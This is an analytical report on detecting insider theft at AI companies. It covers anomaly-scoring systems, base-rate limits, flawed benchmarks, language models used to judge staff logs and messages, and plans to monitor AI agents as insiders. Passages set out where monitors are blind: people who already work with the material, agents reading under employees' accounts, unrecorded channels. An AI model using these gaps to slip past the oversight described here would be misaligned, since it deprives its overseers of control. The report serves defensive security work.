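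Suppose Dorota visits an unfamiliar internal website and her browser sends 200 requests, each with a score of 0.6. Ben opens a chip design, an unpublished paper and a security report, which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Adding the scores would give Dorota 120 and Ben 2.4. With clustering, her requests count once, for 0.6, and Ben's three unrelated accesses still add up to 2.4. Ben's week looks much more like that of someone searching the company for valuable material.

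Analysts investigate the people with the highest totals and skip anyone they examined in the previous week. They also see the clusters, which helps them understand why someone ranked highly. In a trial at Google, this method found a minority of the simulated attackers with ten investigations a day. Simpler ways of combining scores needed far more investigations to find as many.

Facade's main weakness is detecting theft by people who already work with the material. An engineer who copies the training code she writes every day will score low because she regularly uses it. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge this and say that Google relies on other defenses for such cases. At an AI company, those cases include theft by the engineers with the best access to model weights, so Facade can't replace egress controls or canaries.

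Facade would also help little with a shared repository like OpenAI's unless the company logged each project or folder separately, because nearly every engineer would be among the repository's past users. Commands on a training cluster are even harder to score because they often have no fixed resource name to attach a history to, a problem Kantchelian and colleagues leave open.

### When staff change teams

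*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) lists changing behavior as one reason per-person models are hard to run at scale, since analysts who know the organization have to keep adjusting them. For example, if Dorota moves to a team where she opens 40 files a day instead of 20, she scores 4 on her first day. With a 14-day window, her average rises to 30 after a week and her activity varies more, so the same 40 files score only about 0.9. But if the software leaves flagged days out of her average, she may keep scoring 4 until an analyst clears them.

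Canale simulated a product launch, a reorganization and a holiday. False alarms from comparing accounts with their own history rose from 317 to 393 a day, while those from the combined method rose from 30 to 35. Most legitimate changes produced only one new signal at a time, which wasn't enough to trigger an alert under the combined method. Ghantasala and colleagues suggest that when scores shift across the whole company, analysts should check for an organizational change and reset the threshold.

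Facade handles moves better because it doesn't store a fixed profile of each employee. Google updates everyone's context daily, so a new manager and cost center count almost immediately, although meetings and code reviews with new colleagues take longer to build up. The model doesn't need retraining. After a move, Facade should give higher scores to visits to the old team's documents, which could help if nobody has removed the employee's old permissions.

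### When AI agents generate the activity

AI agents can make a person's own average useless. Suppose Dorota's agents open 10,000 files a day under her account, with a standard deviation of 2,000. If she opens an extra 40 files herself, her score rises by only 0.02, compared with 8 in the earlier example. The company needs separate averages for her activity and her agents' activity, which is another reason to give agents their own accounts.

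Behavior alone may not distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary program. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes one of each that ran the same script in the same way and differed only in the remote service they contacted. A rule based on behavior would flag both or neither. Agents usually do what their users asked, so the paper focuses mainly on whether the company has authorized the agent. Checking a list of approved agents can be a better way to determine this than using an anomaly score.

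Novelty also becomes less informative when agents constantly create and run new programs. Canale's simulation illustrates this, although it modeled software installations and developers' builds rather than AI agents. The combined method found 70 percent of attacks that used a new malicious program when no new harmless programs appeared, but 5 percent when 300 appeared each working day, because "never seen before" had become too common a signal to carry much weight.

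Facade doesn't cover AI agents. They have no meetings, managers or code reviewers in the usual sense, and Kantchelian and colleagues say that how to represent them well is an open question. A company could instead score an agent's accesses against the context of the employee who set the task. That seems reasonable for narrow tasks, but an agent that searches the whole company for an answer would often open documents that have little to do with its user's work.

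Agents could also make the access histories Facade depends on less useful. If every employee's assistant reads thousands of documents, each document's past users will start to resemble the whole company, and a thief will look no more unusual than anyone else. Leaving agents' reads out of the histories would prevent this, but the software should still score those reads, since a thief can ask an agent to fetch a file.

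Some vendors already treat AI agents as separate subjects for monitoring. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Exabeam, a security company, has extended behavioral analytics to them, and quotes its product chief on the need to understand "what normal behavior looks like for agents". Normal behavior may be difficult to define for a general-purpose agent, which could fix code in the morning and summarize contracts in the afternoon, both at its user's request.

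## Measuring how many insiders are caught and how many staff are wrongly flagged

Any system that scores staff behavior will miss some thieves and flag some innocent people. The detection rate is the share of malicious activity it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent activity it flags. The probability that an alert is correct, called precision, depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how common malicious activity is among everything monitored. Malicious insiders are so rare that nearly all alerts can be false even when the detection rate is high and the false positive rate is low.

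### The base-rate calculation

A company with 5,000 staff and 250 working days a year has 1.25 million user-days to score. Suppose insiders are stealing something on 20 of them, and the software flags half of those. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, it also flags about 12,500 innocent user-days. Only 10 of the roughly 12,510 alerts are real, a precision of about 0.08 percent, so analysts have to examine about 1,250 alerts for each real one. With a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, there are about 125 false alerts a year, and 10 of the roughly 135 alerts are real, a precision of about 7 percent.

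In general, for a detection rate d, a false positive rate f and a base rate b:

precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is 20 in 1.25 million, or 0.0016 percent. For half the alerts to be right, f has to be about d × b, which is 8 in a million. Improving detection helps much less than reducing false positives. If the software caught all 20 malicious days at a false positive rate of 1 percent, precision would rise only to 0.16 percent.

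The same rates determine how many staff are wrongly flagged. If false alerts fell on people at random, a daily rate of 1 percent would flag about 92 percent of employees at least once a year. A rate of 0.01 percent would flag about 2.5 percent, or some 120 people. The alerts probably fall on fewer people than this, because someone who fixes outages at night or gathers documents for auditors will repeatedly look unusual.

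The figure of 20 malicious days is a guess, and a company can't check it without knowing about every theft. If the true number were 2, precision at the stricter setting would fall from 7 percent to below 1 percent.

### Thresholds and the alert budget

The calculation above makes the stricter setting look better than it is, because it assumes that the software still catches half the malicious days. Companies usually reduce false positives by raising the score at which the software sends an alert, which also removes alerts about thieves whose scores fall below the new threshold.

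Suppose the scores of innocent user-days follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of malicious days follow the same curve with an average of 3. The company could then choose among these settings:

| False positive rate | Malicious days flagged, out of 20 | False alerts a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 12,500 | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 9.3 | 1,250 | 0.7% |
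| 0.01% | 4.7 | 125 | 3.6% |
| 0.001% | 2.1 | 12.5 | 14% |

The last row has the best precision but misses about 90 percent of the malicious days. No row is right for every company, so a company should start from its alert budget. In this example, a budget of ten alerts a day would catch about 11 of the 20 malicious days, compared with about 6 for one alert a day. The first daily alert therefore catches more malicious days than the next nine combined, though a company guarding model weights might still want all ten.

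A company that picks the 1 percent setting without enough analysts to review the alerts gets 50 a day, and its analysts leave 40 of them unread or close them after a glance. Its nominal detection rate is 75 percent, but the real rate depends on which alerts someone examines. The budget should also allow for boredom, because at ten alerts a day, analysts in this example would see more than 200 harmless alerts for each real one, and it is hard to give the 200th the same attention as the first.

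The detection rate per person also differs from the rate per day, because a thief who is active on five days gives the software five chances to raise an alert. If the chance of an alert were 24 percent each day, as in the third row, and the days were independent, the software would have about a 75 percent chance of flagging the thief at least once. The chance is lower in real thefts, because someone who looks normal on Monday will often look normal on Tuesday for the same reason.

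### Near-perfect scores on the CERT dataset

Many research papers report better results than these calculations suggest. Most of them use the CERT dataset, the simulated workplace logs from Carnegie Mellon. *INSIGHT-LLM* (Song and Zheng, 2025) describes two releases of the dataset. Release 4.2 has 1,000 employees and about 32.8 million actions between January 2010 and June 2011, including 7,316 malicious actions by 70 insiders. Release 5.2 has 2,000 employees and 99 insiders.

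Song and Zheng's own detector, which combines several kinds of evidence with a language model, scored a precision of 96 percent and a detection rate of 97 percent on release 4.2, with a false positive rate of 4.8 percent. These figures can't all hold at the dataset's base rate. Across the whole release, these detection and false positive rates would produce about 7,100 correct alerts and 1.6 million false ones, a precision of about 0.45 percent. A precision of 96 percent would require a test in which malicious actions were about as common as innocent ones.

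Elbasheer and Akinfaderin's sequence model has a similar problem, because nearly half the people in its test were malicious. At a company where 5 of 5,000 staff were malicious, the same error rates would mean that fewer than 2 percent of the people it flagged were guilty.

The same detector can score very differently depending on whether results are counted by user-day or by person. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) includes results for a one-class SVM, a standard method that learns a boundary around normal activity, on release 4.2 of the CERT dataset. (The paper wrongly calls CERT a real enterprise dataset.) For user-days, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and is low if either is low, was 0.021. Only about 1 in 90 of the days it flagged was malicious. For people, the F1 score was 0.45, because it flagged 50 of the 70 insiders and about 100 innocent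 employees. A vendor could truthfully advertise the per-person score while its customer's analysts had to review the user-day alerts.

Even with a realistic base rate, the thefts in the CERT dataset would be fairly easy to find. In one scenario, an employee starts working after hours, uses removable drives, uploads data to wikileaks.org and then resigns. In another, an employee looks for work at a competitor and copies much more than usual to USB drives before leaving. Real thieves sometimes act like this, but an engineer who quietly reads training documents each week does not.

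CERT's logs also look artificial. *Chimera* (2025) presents ChimeraLog, a rival dataset made by language-model agents playing employees. For the paper, five security experts rated the realism of 100 log entries from each of several datasets. CERT averaged 1.78 out of 5, compared with 4.20 for ChimeraLog and 4.25 for TWOS, which records real people in a competition. The experts objected mainly to CERT's randomly generated text, much of which is meaningless. The timing of its activity looked normal, so the problem is worst for tools that analyze message text. The study was small and the researchers were promoting their own dataset, but the experts agreed closely with one another.

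Flynt (2026) reports in *OrgForge-IT* that four detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on ChimeraLog. *Chimera* also reports sharp drops when a detector trained on one dataset was tested on another. Its CERT tests used release 6.2, which has only five insiders. A detector tested on some days of their activity was almost certainly trained on other days from the same people, so its score doesn't show how well it would catch an insider it hadn't seen before.

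CERT also lacks much of what an AI company would monitor. Flynt notes that CERT has no records from the service that checks logins across applications, no chat threads or code reviews, and no attacks that begin by deceiving a colleague. CERT predates language models, so it has no prompts or AI agents acting for employees.

Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, had to correct errors in the dataset's released calendars of malicious days. The paper also questions a popular measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious user-day scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. In release 4.2 of the dataset, 99.53 percent of these comparisons are between days of two different people. A high AUC can therefore partly reflect who a worker is, and it is weak evidence that the software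 can pick out the day on which a particular person stole something.

### Planting thefts in a real company's logs

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tried a more realistic approach in Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a $35 million program that ran from 2011 to 2014. One of its projects, PRODIGAL, had a $9 million budget and was meant to show analysts the five most serious threats each day.

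*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) tested PRODIGAL on the logs of a real company with about 5,500 staff. Monitoring software on their computers recorded roughly 1,000 actions per person per day, including file access, email and browsing. An independent red team (people who play the attacker), led by the same CERT group, invented thefts based on known cases and added matching log entries to the records of real employees whose ordinary work suited the story. The researchers received the answers only after submitting their results, so they could not tune their detectors to the planted cases.

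The red team planted activity on 98 user-days of 13 people in September 2012 and on 44 user-days of 6 people in October. In the main scenario, three colleagues stole intellectual property to start a company. Senator and colleagues ran 484 experiments over the two months. The table compares two of their methods. The first, RPAD, learns to tell real user-days from artificial ones made by mixing measurements at random. The second looks for someone leading a small group of thieves, a pattern close to the planted scenario.

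| Method and month | AUC | Planted days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPAD, September | 0.970 | 2 of 98 | 3 | 72 |
| Group leader, September | 0.806 | 9 of 98 | 43 | 48 |
| RPAD, October | 0.979 | 2 of 44 | 5 | 37 |
| Group leader, October | 0.789 | 6 of 44 | 12 | 15 |

Even with an AUC of 0.979, the average planted day ranked below about 2 percent of innocent days, or some 3,000 of the month's roughly 150,000 user-days. The group-leader method had a much lower AUC because it ignored every day that didn't fit its assumptions, yet it was far more useful to an analyst with time for 50 alerts. Another method placed five planted targets in its top 100 despite an AUC of 0.301, which is worse than guessing. A company choosing software should ask how many staged thefts appear among the alerts it has time to review, and pay little attention to the AUC.

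The follow-up, *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014), covered eight months of logs from the same company, with 27 planted cases of 13 kinds. It averaged the scores of several detectors because the best one changed from month to month. The combined method's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.90. In the months when the two could be compared, it also beat detectors designed for particular kinds of theft, which is encouraging for a company that doesn't know what kind of theft to expect.

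Some individual cases ranked very high. In October, days from two three-person insider groups ranked 17th and 13th out of the 150,000. The planted entries made up only about 0.5 to 0.6 percent of those employees' activity that month, but the thieves stood out because their file use surged over five days. In April 2013, a planted day from another case ranked first overall. An analyst who read one alert per working day would have reached all three cases within a month.

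However, those ranks came from the best detector for each month, which Young and colleagues could identify only because they later received the answers. Each ranking also covered a whole month. By the CERT group's count, two-thirds of known insider cases develop in less than a month, so a monthly list would often arrive after the theft. Senator and colleagues said in 2013 that their system was not yet ready for use. They added that a test can only measure how well detectors find the behavior the red team happened to plant. Their detector for unusual browsing did badly because the planted thieves hardly used the web.

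### Google's trial of Facade

Google later tested Facade, its system for scoring how well a person and a resource fit together, on searches carried out by real people. Fifteen full-time employees with an interest in security, most of them software engineers, spent up to two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. They all knew the company's internal tools. They used their existing access, could work together, and chose their own methods, but Google told them not to take any data out.

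Each volunteer had one of four targets. Investigators then used their reports to identify 980 events in Facade's logs that belonged to the attacks:

| Target | Documents | Database tables | Internal web services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, including source code and model weights | 60 | 5 | 260 | 325 |
| An unreleased hardware product | 123 | 8 | 176 | 307 |
| Security research, including unpublished vulnerabilities | 54 | 3 | 123 | 180 |
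| A media-sharing platform | 21 | 20 | 127 | 168 |

The 980 attack events were hidden among roughly 100 million events during the trial. The company has more than 100,000 employees and about 10 billion events a year. The highest-scoring attack event was in the top 0.0003 percent, or 3 in a million, so analysts working down the list would have examined about 300 events before reaching it. Kantchelian and colleagues give 0.0003 percent as Facade's false positive rate for single events, but that is the rate for finding only the first attack event, and most of the 980 scored lower. At a rate of 0.01 percent, analysts would have about 10,000 events to review, or some 700 a day.

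Scoring people was more practical. With ten audits a day, or about 0.01 percent of the workforce, Facade found three to four of the 15 attackers. That is 140 audits over 14 days, or 35 to 47 for each attacker found. Most security teams would be happy with that ratio, but it missed 11 or 12 attackers. The sample is also small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for 4 out of 15 is wide, at about 8 to 55 percent. The calculation also assumes the volunteers acted independently, although some could have worked together.

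Kantchelian and colleagues assume that analysts recognize an attack when they see one. Someone auditing ten people a day may accept a plausible excuse, so the real detection rate could be lower. But volunteers who took nothing out could not trigger egress controls or DLP software, which might have caught some of those Facade missed. The trial also did not test theft by people who already work with the material, which is Facade's main weakness.

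Attacks on the AI research target may have been harder to detect because 80 percent of the attack events involved web services, and Kantchelian and colleagues find that Facade works better on documents and database tables. One likely reason is that a web address is a poor guide to what someone looked at. An AI company could improve on this by logging which experiment or model a person opened on an internal site.

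Google also tested how much bad training data Facade could tolerate. To imitate old thefts that nobody had noticed, Kantchelian and colleagues copied the attack events into the training logs as normal activity. With up to four copies of each event, Facade could still find some of the attack when only 1 event in 100,000 was audited. With 256 copies or more, it did worse than random selection. Performance also fell once about 1 percent of the training events were attributed to the wrong person. Kantchelian and colleagues consider that error rate unacceptable in normal operations, but a company whose AI agents act under employees' accounts could easily exceed it.

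A model trained on logs that ended a year before the attack did almost as well at the strictest settings as one trained on recent logs. Google also checks that certain categories of employees aren't overrepresented among the people Facade flags, which matters because a small group can have a high false positive rate even when the overall rate is low.

The current version of the paper, from August 2026, reports the same trial, with the same 980 events, as the 2024 version. The results therefore don't show how Facade would perform now that AI agents open files for many employees.

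A smaller company might do better or worse. With 5,000 employees, auditing 0.01 percent of staff a day means auditing one person every two days, so ten audits a day would let analysts look 20 times as far down the ranking as Google did. But the model would have far fewer people and accesses to learn from, so its ranking might be less accurate.

### How real cases come to light

Trials measure whether software can detect a staged theft. They don't show how companies first discover real insiders, which may be through monitoring, a coworker's report or a call from outside. Song and Zheng cite Ponemon Institute surveys that put the average time to contain an insider incident at more than 80 days and the average annual loss at $17.4 million per organization. These figures also don't show who or what first noticed the incidents, and they are linked to a vendor, since DTEX, which sells monitoring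 software, hosts the 2025 survey.

A company can collect better evidence from its own cases by recording what first raised suspicion and whether the software had already flagged the person. Rippling, for example, says that a reporter's question first raised its suspicion and that it then used search logs to identify a suspect. That counts as a success for logging and investigation, but not for automated detection.

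With enough cases, a company could estimate how many insiders it has missed by using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose monitoring finds 6 insiders and tips from colleagues find 5, with 3 people found both ways. If the two routes are independent, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3, or 10. The company knows of 8, so about 2 remain undiscovered. With so few cases the estimate is very rough, and it is probably too low, since insiders who take care to avoid the software are likely to be careful around colleagues too.

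## Using language models to read staff activity and messages

Language models can use both file counts, which can show that an engineer copied a folder, and chat messages, which may show why. A company can have them score logs written out as text, judge messages and documents for signs of risk, or search backwards from a leak to the people who could have caused it. The first two uses require picking out a few thieves among thousands of honest staff, so they face the same base-rate problem as other monitoring. It is much easier to get useful results from a leak search because the leak is known to have happened.

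### Asking a general-purpose model to judge logs

The simplest way to score logs is to put them in a prompt and ask a language model which entries look like insider activity. This needs no training data, and a company could set it up in an afternoon.

Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, tried this on 385 artificial log entries, four of which recorded insider threats. Each entry listed details such as the user, device, command and network addresses. They ran the entries through Claude Sonnet 3.7 (released February 2025) and GPT-4o (released May 2024) three times each. Both models flagged all four threats every time, but Sonnet 3.7 also flagged about 10 percent of the harmless entries and GPT-4o about 44 percent. As a result, only about 9 percent of Sonnet 3.7's alerts and 2 percent of GPT-4o's were correct.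 If a company of 5,000 people generated 2,000 file-log entries per person per day, it would get about a million false alerts a day at Sonnet 3.7's rate.

Four threats are also too few to establish a detection rate, since catching all of them is consistent with a true rate from about 40 to 100 percent. Sonnet 3.7 had generated the log entries itself, which may have helped it recognize the threats. Gelman and colleagues also report AUCs of 0.994 and 0.960, but their formula uses the correct answer to set each entry's score, so these figures mean very little.

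A more elaborate method splits the work between two models. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, put each person's logins, file use, emails, browsing and device use in order and divide them into overlapping windows of ten events. One model gives each window 17 risk scores between 0 and 1, for things like USB use, after-hours activity and access that doesn't fit the person's job. The other receives only these scores, 20 windows at a time, and labels each window harmless or malicious. The scoring model can also receive the three most similar windows from the person's past.

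On release 5.2 of the simulated CERT logs, the best combination of models was Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) for scoring and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B (January 2025) for labeling. It caught 94 percent of the malicious windows with a precision of 49 percent, for an F1 score of 64 percent. However, 4,410 of the 9,571 test windows were malicious, so flagging every window would have given an F1 score of 63 percent. The published figures imply that the system wrongly flagged about 86 percent of the harmless windows.

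Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that precision would be lower on ordinary traffic, and they report another measure that can't be raised by flagging everything. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no skill. The system scored 0.146, which is better than chance but far too low for use on staff. All the test windows came from the logs of the 99 malicious users, so the test doesn't show how the method would treat someone who never did anything wrong.

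A more useful comparison within the study used DeepSeek for both jobs. Access to the person's past activity cut false alarms from 87 to 67 percent of the harmless windows. The version without that access still had the higher F1 score, because it flagged more windows of both kinds, harmful and harmless. A company choosing by F1 score would therefore have picked the version with more false alarms.

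Both studies used models that were at least one to two years old by late 2026. Current models would probably do better, but how much better is unknown. A false positive rate of 10 percent per log entry would have to fall many thousandfold before analysts could review the alerts.

### Training a model on innocent days

Instead of asking a model for its opinion, a company can train it to predict what ordinary staff do and measure how badly it predicts a new day. The software writes each user-day out as text, and the training data include only people with no recorded misuse. The anomaly score is the average surprisal over the day's T tokens:

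s = (1/T) × Σ −ln p(token | everything before it)

Suppose the model gives three ordinary tokens in Dorota's day a probability of 0.5 each, and a token that records a USB copy a probability of 0.01. Their surprisals are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 4.6, so the day's score, which is the average, is 1.7. If the USB token had been another ordinary token, the score would have been 0.7.

In a November 2026 audit of such detectors, Angdembay found that part of this score reflected how hard a person's profile was to predict, rather than their behavior. The profile appeared at the start of each day's text and included calendar details, the person's place in the organization and simulated personality traits.

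The audit measured the effect with AUROC (called AUC earlier), a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5. It also calculated a version that compares each insider's malicious days only with that person's normal days. The detector was Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, trained on release 4.2 of the CERT data.

| Text counted in the score | Compared with everyone's normal days | Compared with the same person's normal days |
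|---|---|---|
| Profile and behavior | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behavior only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

Ignoring the profile part of the score improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders. The profile part alone was little better than guessing, so including it mostly added noise. For example, suppose a profile has 20 tokens with an average surprisal of 3, while Dorota's behavior averages 1 on a normal day and 1.5 on the day of a theft. If the theft day has 80 tokens of behavior, it scores (20 × 3 + 80 × 1.5) / 100, or 1.8. A normal Friday with only 20 tokens of behavior scores (20 × 3 + 20 × 1) / 40, or 2.0, so the software would rank it above the day of the theft.

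An analyst still has some work to do even with a score of 0.851. If an insider steals on one day and works normally on 20 others, about three of the normal days will rank above the theft on average.

The profile also affects the score even when it is left out of the calculation, because the model still uses it to predict behavior. When Angdembay paired a day's activity with another person's profile, the trained model predicted the same behavior less well. Some of this influence is desirable, since copying code is normal for an engineer but unusual for an accountant. But a company should know which personal details its model receives, and there seems to be little reason to include personality traits.

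### What an explanation of a flag is worth

One way to explain a high score to an analyst is to use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into patterns called features. The explanation then lists the features that are most active on days of misuse. These features may not represent the concept of an insider.

Angdembay's tests give little support to that reading. In release 6.2 of the data, which has five insiders, the five features chosen to explain misuse were active on only 14 of 73 malicious days held back for testing, all from two people. Changing which innocent staff the software used for comparison also replaced many of the chosen features. An explanation could therefore depend heavily on whose activity the company picked as normal.

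The audit also removed the chosen features from the model to see whether its predictions changed, this time using release 4.2. Without them, the model was slightly worse at predicting behavior on 1,362 malicious days. But the effect was no larger than on matched normal days, so the features seem to help the model predict work in general.

Interpreting a removal like this requires a control, an equally large change to the model's internal activity that leaves the features in place. Researchers have two standard ways to measure whether two changes are similar. Angdembay calculated how far the measure would have to move, in the least favorable direction, to eliminate the difference between removal and control. In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, moving the measure by at most 18 percent of the distance between the two standard ones eliminated at least 58 percent of the difference or reversed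 it. Random adjustments of the same size usually changed little, so an ordinary robustness check would have missed this sensitivity. Most of these runs used general-purpose models reading logs or web text. On the detectors trained to find insiders, the difference was often too small to measure.

The audit didn't study analysts, so it doesn't show whether such explanations lead to worse decisions. But a company shouldn't tell an employee that "the insider feature" activated. It is much safer to show the analyst the log entries that raised the score most, since a person can check those against a calendar or a project ticket.

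### Judging messages and logs together

A model that reviews messages usually works on one person at a time. It receives the person's messages, a timeline of their logged activity and a description of what counts as a risk. It then returns a verdict with supporting evidence. Flynt tested ten models on this task using OrgForge-IT, a simulated company published in March 2026. The simulation covers 51 days and contains 2,904 records, 96.4 percent of them harmless.

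The simulation has three insiders. Jordan carelessly leaves a password in code. Tasha, who is disgruntled, sends passive-aggressive Slack messages, logs in at odd hours and reads other departments' project tickets. Over several days, Jax copies files in bulk, compresses them and moves them to cloud storage or a removable drive. Jax also emails internal data to a personal address.

At the triage stage, the model reads the logs in seven-day windows and escalates anyone who shows at least two warning signs. At the verdict stage, it reads each escalated person's full timeline and Slack history and classifies them as innocent, suspicious or a likely threat. The two-sign rule would always miss Jordan, whose only warning sign is an exposed password, so a separate scan looks for those. The main results cover only Tasha and Jax.

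All ten models found both of them, and eight made the same triage decisions. The models differed in their verdicts on Chris, an innocent employee. Jax phones Chris, and 17 minutes later someone logs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar Mac on a home internet connection. Chris keeps working normally on his own devices the same day.

| Models | Innocent staff flagged before any insider acted | Innocent staff escalated at triage | Verdict on Chris |
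|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Devstral 2 | 2% | 1 | Innocent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, Mistral Large, Qwen3-Coder | 2% | 1 | Wrongly suspected |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 3 | Wrongly suspected |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 39 | Wrongly suspected |

Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 noticed that the strange login didn't match Chris's usual devices and concluded that someone else must have been using his account. The other models had the same information. Sonnet 4.6 even noted that all of Chris's other logins that day came from his known device, but called him suspicious. DeepSeek v3.2 labeled him both a victim of social engineering and suspicious. An analyst who read only the verdict would have opened a case against Chris, even though Jax had attacked him.

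The gap between the two groups is limited evidence, since it rests on one verdict about one fictional person. But eight of ten models made the same mistake, which is a good reason to consider whether an account was stolen whenever a model implicates its owner. A company could also instruct the model to assess whether someone else might have been using the account, and to list the evidence for that separately.

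OrgForge-IT is easier than real monitoring in several ways. The simulation produces about 57 records a day for the whole company, while the monitoring software in the PRODIGAL trial recorded about 1,000 actions per person. Some records contain hints that a real log wouldn't, such as a field on Jax's final file transfer that gives the day the copying began. The simulation also records a call between two private phones, which a real company would have no record of. Even the best models still flagged 1 of 48 innocent people during the quiet period before the insiders acted, a rate that would flag about 100 people at a company of 5,000.

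When Flynt replaced the list of behaviors in the prompt with a conversational description, the four models tested gave equally accurate verdicts but made up their own labels for the behaviors. Haiku 4.5 produced 23 such labels, and the scoring program counted none of them. A security team that counts alerts by type would miss alerts for the same reason, so it needs to give the model a fixed list of terms.

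### Searching backwards from a leak

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* says the company uses this tool to trace leaks to the press. The article summarizes a February 2026 report in The Information that cites one person familiar with the matter. When a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the system, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The headline on Stephanie Palazzolo's original story says the system also compares news articles with access logs, which could narrow the list to people who opened a file.

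Investigators can do this by hand, as Rippling did with its Slack search logs. A language model helps most when a story paraphrases its source document. It can connect "a launch before the holidays" in an article to a planning document that gives December 12 as the release date. A keyword search would miss that connection.

Suppose an article gives an unreleased model's name, its launch date and a remark from a meeting. At a company of 5,000, perhaps 300 people opened the launch plan, 120 were in the channel that used the name, and 15 attended the meeting. If four people are in all three groups and one of them was the only source, the search has cut the list of possible sources from 5,000 to four, a far greater reduction than any anomaly score achieves.

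But the reporter may have had two sources, one who knew the name and another who attended the meeting, in which case all four people on the list could be innocent. The source could also have heard everything over lunch and never opened a file. Executives, their assistants and the security team will appear on a lot of these lists because they can see almost everything, so appearing on several proves less than it seems to. The method is also much weaker if it counts everyone who could have opened a file, especially in a company where thousands of people share the same folders.

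The Decoder says it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. OpenAI did dismiss three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI gave no details of the alleged violations. The researchers denied being the source of a story in The Information about security concerns over the company's Astra model.

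In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Neither report mentions the leak-tracing system, and no dismissal appears to have been publicly tied to it. These firings are therefore not evidence that the system works or that OpenAI used it on the three researchers.

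The Decoder also speculates that the system is based on an internal agent that OpenAI's engineers have described. The agent lets employees analyze data by asking questions in plain language, and it can draw on Slack and Google Docs. Whether or not this is right, a company that already has an assistant with access to everyone's documents and messages could turn it into a leak-tracing tool just by giving the security team wider permissions.

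### Anthropic's plan to monitor AI development

The October 19, 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of "moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state" for internal AI development by January 1, 2027. Anthropic wants complete, central records of all its critical development work, and plans to have AI search them for security threats and for concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". The stated purposes include preventing theft and sabotage and checking that nobody has tampered with a model's training.

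This is a target, and the roadmap gives no error rates. It also doesn't specify whether the records will include private chats and email, or who will see the AI's findings. A separate goal is for investigations of attacks by customers to have "minimal or no human involvement" by the same date. The roadmap doesn't propose that for employees, and it shouldn't, given how the models in OrgForge-IT treated Chris.

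Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap but shares the full version with all full-time employees. Its staff therefore have a better idea of how the company plans to monitor them than staff at most companies do. An insider who wanted to steal from the company could also read the plan, though it would probably be much less useful to them than the list of rules and thresholds.

### What banks' experience can and can't add

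Banks and brokerage firms have monitored staff messages for far longer than AI companies have. In the United States, FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokerage firms, requires them to review employees' business correspondence. Firms have traditionally searched for suspicious words and phrases and had compliance staff read the matches. A language model can also use context to recognize that "let's take this offline" is routine in a chat about a broken printer but could be an attempt to avoid monitoring in a chat about tomorrow's price.

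Independent error rates for monitoring traders' messages are hard to find, because firms have little reason to publish how many of their alerts turn out to be wrong, and vendors choose which results to advertise. The task also differs from detecting theft at an AI company. Traders who fix a price together have to communicate with each other, while an engineer who takes training code doesn't have to write to anyone.

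Monitoring misses messages that employees send through channels the company doesn't record. Since 2021, US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for failing to keep business messages that employees sent through WhatsApp, personal texts and similar channels. If so many people in a heavily monitored industry used unrecorded channels for ordinary business, a company should expect someone planning a theft to use them too.

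A company can estimate some of what the model misses by having people read a random sample of the messages it didn't flag. If they read 3,000 and find no problems, fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged messages is probably a missed problem. If staff send a million messages a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 missed messages a day. To show that the model probably misses fewer than ten a day, people would have to read about 300,000 messages and find no problems. Testing detection with staged messages takes less work.

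### Fewer human readers, more messages read

The strongest practical argument for language models is their low cost. A million messages a day, at 5 kilobytes each, come to about 1.25 billion tokens, which a model could process for $1,250 at an assumed price of a dollar per million tokens. At ten seconds per message, people would need about 2,800 hours to read them, or a full working day for about 350 employees. A company without that many people to read messages won't have them to review alerts either. To keep false alerts to ten a day, the model could wrongly flag no more than 1 message in 100,000.

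Companies can also argue that having a language model read messages protects privacy. If a keyword search sends analysts 5,000 messages a day and a language model sends them ten, far fewer people have a colleague read about their divorce or their doctor's appointment. This is an improvement for a company that already reviews everyone's messages.

At an ordinary company where no one reads staff messages, most of the privacy staff have comes from the sheer volume, which can reach a million messages a day. A language model makes it possible to examine every message, and its summaries may be more revealing than the originals because they put scattered remarks in one place. Anyone with access can also ask new questions later, such as who has been talking to recruiters or who is ill.

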